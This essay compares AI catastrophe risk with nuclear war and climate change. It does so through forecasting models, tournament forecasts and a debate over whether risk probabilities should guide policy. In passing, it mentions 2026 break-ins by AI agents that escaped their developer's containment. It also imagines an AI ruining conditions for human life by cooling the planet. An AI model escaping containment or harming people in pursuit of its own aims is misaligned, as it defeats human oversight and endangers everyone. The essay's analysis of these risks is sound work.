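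Politics may now matter as much as capability in forecasting AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, mostly came true, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by the middle of 2026, which its authors say has not happened.

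The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows down, but after the pauses of 2026 readers cannot safely assume that. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance that the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if development continues at full speed, and a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it until 2028. The overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 36 per cent. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is little help in estimating the chance of such a slowdown.

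## How the risk compares with nuclear war and climate change

A timeline gives the chance that general AI arrives by a certain date. Readers can combine it with a separate estimate of the chance that general AI's arrival ends in disaster, and then compare the risk with older dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. The result depends a good deal on how far ahead they look, because these dangers build up over time in different ways.

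In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows the longer the condition lasts. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. Plainer names are recurring risk and transition risk.

### How each risk grows

Nuclear war is a recurring risk. As long as countries keep nuclear weapons, every year carries some chance of war. If the yearly chance is *h* and never changes, the chance of at least one nuclear war in *T* years is

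*1 − (1 − h)^T*

The chance of going *T* years without a war is (1 − h)^T, where *h* is the chance of a war in any one year. If *h* is 1 per cent, the chance of a war is about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred.

The AI catastrophes that worry researchers most would come from deploying AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. That is largely a transition risk, and its size over a given period is

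*chance that general AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does*

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the risk from superintelligent AI in the same way. Waiting does not by itself add to a transition risk. A world that takes forty years to build general AI still faces that risk only once, and the extra years may help if people use them to prepare.

Climate damage grows with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the warming at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds nearly 0.2°C a decade. If emissions stayed at that level until 2100, they would add about 1.3°C to the warming so far. Climate change is already happening, so a probability of climate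 catastrophe means little without a definition of how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

AI may not fit the transition formula neatly. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux compares AI to climate change and worries less about a sudden event than about gradually worsening harms. If he is right, much of the danger would come in the decades after general AI arrives, and a forecaster would have to say how many of those decades the conditional chance covers.

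### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Suppose nuclear war has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing one each year, and general AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing one if it arrives.

Two people could accept all this and still have different timelines. One might give general AI a 3 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, close to Davidson's prior for calendar years, and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. The other might give it a 90 per cent chance within ten years, in line with the boldest forecasts of late 2026, and 95 per cent by 2100.

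| Risk | Next ten years | By 2100 (74 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2% | 14% |
| AI, long timeline | 3% × 5% = 0.15% | 80% × 5% = 4% |
| AI, short timeline | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 95% × 5% = 4.75% |

Over ten years, the person with the long timeline should consider nuclear war about 13 times as dangerous as AI, while the person with the short timeline should consider AI more than twice as dangerous as nuclear war. Over the period to 2100, the timeline makes little difference, and both should consider nuclear war around three times as dangerous as AI.

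The choice of timeline barely affects the century-long comparison because both people expect general AI this century. Someone who gave general AI only a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 would put the AI risk at 1 per cent. The comparison is also sensitive to *h*, the yearly chance of nuclear war. If *h* is 0.05 per cent, the nuclear risk by 2100 falls to 3.6 per cent, and AI becomes the slightly greater danger on either timeline.

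The distinction also matters for how fast to build AI. If general AI would end the nuclear danger, delaying it by ten years adds 2 percentage points of nuclear risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the conditional risk of AI from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent. If general AI would do nothing about nuclear weapons, delay leaves the nuclear risk unchanged, and even a small gain in safety justifies waiting. In his 2014 book, Bostrom mostly urged caution. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that he made a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration" towards superintelligence in a working paper that year.

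### What forecasters have estimated

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates, which are his own judgements. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all risks together at 1 in 6. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of what happens to them.

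The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected judgements from many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

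The table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and from a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. Mass death means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
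| Mass death from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Mass death from AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Mass death from nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Mass death from nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
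| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

These forecasts follow the pattern of the worked example. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause mass death by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. The experts thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause it by 2030, but less likely by 2050.

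The difference between a recurring risk and a transition risk also shows up in the yearly chances. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converts the nuclear forecasts into yearly rates. The experts' rate is 0.11 or 0.12 per cent for every end date, as expected if the danger is about the same each year. The same conversion for the AI experts gives yearly rates of about 0.04 per cent until 2030, 0.24 per cent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15 per cent for the rest of the century. They apparently expected the danger to peak around the time advanced AI arrived.

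After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives the highest chance of AGI by 2070 that is consistent with both answers, about 23 per cent for the superforecasters and 33 per cent for the experts. Both are far below what most forecasters would say now. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other. A superforecaster who now thought AGI by 2070 nearly certain, but had changed no other views, would have to raise their estimate of the extinction risk about fourfold.

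The superforecasters also raised their conditional estimate from 1 to 3 per cent when the question ran to 2200 instead of 2100, while the experts raised theirs only from 6 to 7 per cent. So the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come well after AGI arrived, which is closer to Boudreaux's view than to the view that the risk is confined to the transition.

AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war by Ord's numbers and about five times as dangerous by the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports both sets of numbers but writes in the same post that Ord and the superforecasters agree on how much more likely AI is than nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord's wider definition probably accounts for part of the difference, because he counts AI taking control of the world and leaving people alive as a catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction in the tournament.

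### How the tournament's forecasts have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI ability an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

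This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on when AI will arrive. We can infer little from it about their judgement of what happens afterwards, which none of the 38 questions tested. The institute also found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Newer estimates for nuclear war

Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives the same medians for a later article version. The table compares these answers with earlier surveys, and its yearly figures for 2024 are converted from the answers for the period before 2045.

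| Survey | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 0.45% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.05 to 0.06% |
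| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The highest rate is about forty times the lowest, partly because the events differ so much in severity. But the superforecasters gave about the same yearly chance of losing 10 million people as of losing 800 million, although every war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The two estimates came from different groups, and events between 2022 and 2024 could have changed some minds. Even so, a twofold difference between surveys like these does not mean much. The 0.2 per cent in the worked example is within the range, though it is high for a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

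The yearly chance also changes with politics. The median expert in 2024 thought that armed conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The constant *h* in the formula is therefore best understood as an average over calm and dangerous years.

The US Congress also asked for an official comparison of the main global risks. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and estimates likelihoods only where its researchers thought they could. According to RAND, overall risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing in the coming decade.

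### Mass death and extinction

The more dangerous technology is not the same for every outcome. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause mass death by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figure by their figure for mass death suggests that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty for nuclear war. (These are ratios of medians, so they are only rough.)

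The forecasters thought people would survive a nuclear war mainly because most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and few countries would waste a warhead on a Pacific island or the Arctic tundra. Some argued similarly that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might not set out to kill anyone but still destroy the conditions people need to live, for instance by cooling the planet to suit its computers.

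Climate change is hard to place in this comparison because the tournament's table of catastrophes has no row for it. The superforecasters put the chance of mass death from any cause by 2100 at about 9 per cent. Their figures for AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and natural disasters add up to about 8 per cent, which leaves little for other causes such as climate change. Medians cannot strictly be added, but most superforecasters evidently did not expect climate change to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

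That threshold also excludes most of the harm from climate change. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and malnutrition, which would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. By comparison, a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of losing 800 million people averages 400,000 deaths a year. Climate change and nuclear war are therefore in the same range when measured by expected deaths over the next few decades, but nearly all the published estimates put AI well ahead of both as an extinction risk.

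### How good the evidence is

Climate forecasts are the best supported of the three. Scientists have measured temperature and carbon dioxide for decades, and they know how much warming each extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes to within a factor of about 2.3. The effect of warming on harvests, migration and government is much less certain, and nobody has a tested model of how a civilisation collapses. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore depends on judgement as well as physics.

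Nuclear arsenals exist, and their owners have plans for using them. The historical record is harder to interpret. Many forecasters in the tournament counted no past catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some used the rule of three, by which something that has never happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years that limit is 3.9 per cent, which is too high to exclude any of the estimates in the table.

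Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but the estimate depends on how likely each one was to lead to war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If there were ten such incidents in 77 years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was about 0.13 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 1.3 per cent. Historians can debate the number of incidents, but they cannot determine from archives how likely Petrov was to decide differently.

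Forecasters disagreed even more about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. This disagreement probably explains why the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction was seven times the superforecasters', but their estimate for mass death was only twice as high.

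AI has no comparable record. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that a developer can fail to contain its own systems, but they killed nobody, and it is unclear how to use such incidents to estimate the chance that a far more capable system would do lasting harm. Forecasters can compare their predictions of AI progress with results, but they cannot test their estimate of the conditional risk, 5 per cent in the worked example, until general AI exists.

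### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are guesses and that governments should not act on them. A forecaster can normally defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases or to a reliable theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often a very large one occurs. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar cases and no such theory.

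A forecaster's good record is also little reason to trust their estimates of very small risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor show. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. By one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks and still have an excellent record.

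The estimates also vary a lot. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the high figures partly reflect who takes part. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Wording also affects the estimates. In a parallel survey of the public, the median chance of human extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked the question differently.

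Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

One reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it ignores the forecasts. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills 800 million people, and costs as much as saving 8,000 lives by other means. Rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' median of 2 per cent is about 200 times that, so even someone who thinks they exaggerate tenfold should accept the rule. If the rule cost a thousand times as much, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and the choice would depend on whether the superforecasters' 2 per cent or the experts' 12 per cent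 is nearer the truth. The objection is therefore strongest against very costly policies, such as halting AI development, which are the policies Narayanan and Kapoor have most in mind.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the numbers on other grounds too. Hickman worked for Metaculus at the time and had helped to run the tournament. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make forecasts without numbers, for example when they say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. She adds that governments plan for nuclear war even though it also lacks a good set of past cases.

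Putting a number on a risk also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's examples happens to show. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000. By the sceptic's own reasoning, the original estimate was at least ten times too low, which nobody could have noticed if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

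A compromise is to report a range instead of a single figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a method for doing this called Belief and Plausibility. Its example is a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. The three sides you have seen don't justify narrowing that to one in three. For AI the range would be very wide, which would reflect the uncertainty but give a minister less to work with than a single number.

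### When one risk increases another

The worked example treats AI and nuclear war as separate dangers, but they may overlap. RAND's assessment lists nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and several teams in the tournament did the same. If a country launched its nuclear missiles because it feared that a rival was about to build superintelligence, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths under either heading. The forecaster would overstate the total by counting them under both, or understate it by leaving them out of each on the assumption that the other covers them.

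A race to build general AI could greatly increase the risk of nuclear war. If it tripled the yearly chance from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent for five years, the risk over those years would rise from 1 to 3 per cent. The extra 2 percentage points are far more than the 0.15 per cent that AI contributes over ten years on the long timeline, and nearly half of the 4.5 per cent it contributes on the short one.

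Climate change interacts with the other dangers too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* includes an essay on how climate change and nuclear weapons converge. Crop failures and migration could worsen disputes between nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan. But AI might reduce some of these risks, for instance by speeding up work on clean energy. Nobody has measured these effects, and an estimate that leaves them out could be too high or too low.

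### How long each risk leaves for a response

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, so nearly all the useful work has to happen before an attack begins. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, but gave only a 15 per cent chance that those states would set one up. Multiplying the two gives an expected reduction of less than 4 per cent.

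Climate change leaves decades to act, but the response is also slow. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, or about eight seconds of the world's emissions. Each year of delay at today's level of emissions adds a fairly predictable amount of warming, nearly 0.02°C, and there is no single date after which acting becomes pointless.

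With AI, the time left to prepare is the time until general AI arrives, and nobody knows how long that is. Suppose a safety measure takes five years to develop, and that general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. If it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, it has a 68 per cent chance of arriving before the measure is ready. If the ten-year chance is 3 per cent, the chance of it arriving before the measure is ready falls to 1.5 per cent.

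This makes short timelines more dangerous than the worked example suggests. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent with the measure in place and 10 per cent without it, the ten-year risk from AI on the short timeline rises from 4.5 to 7.9 per cent. The risk would be 5.5 per cent if the measure took only one year to develop.
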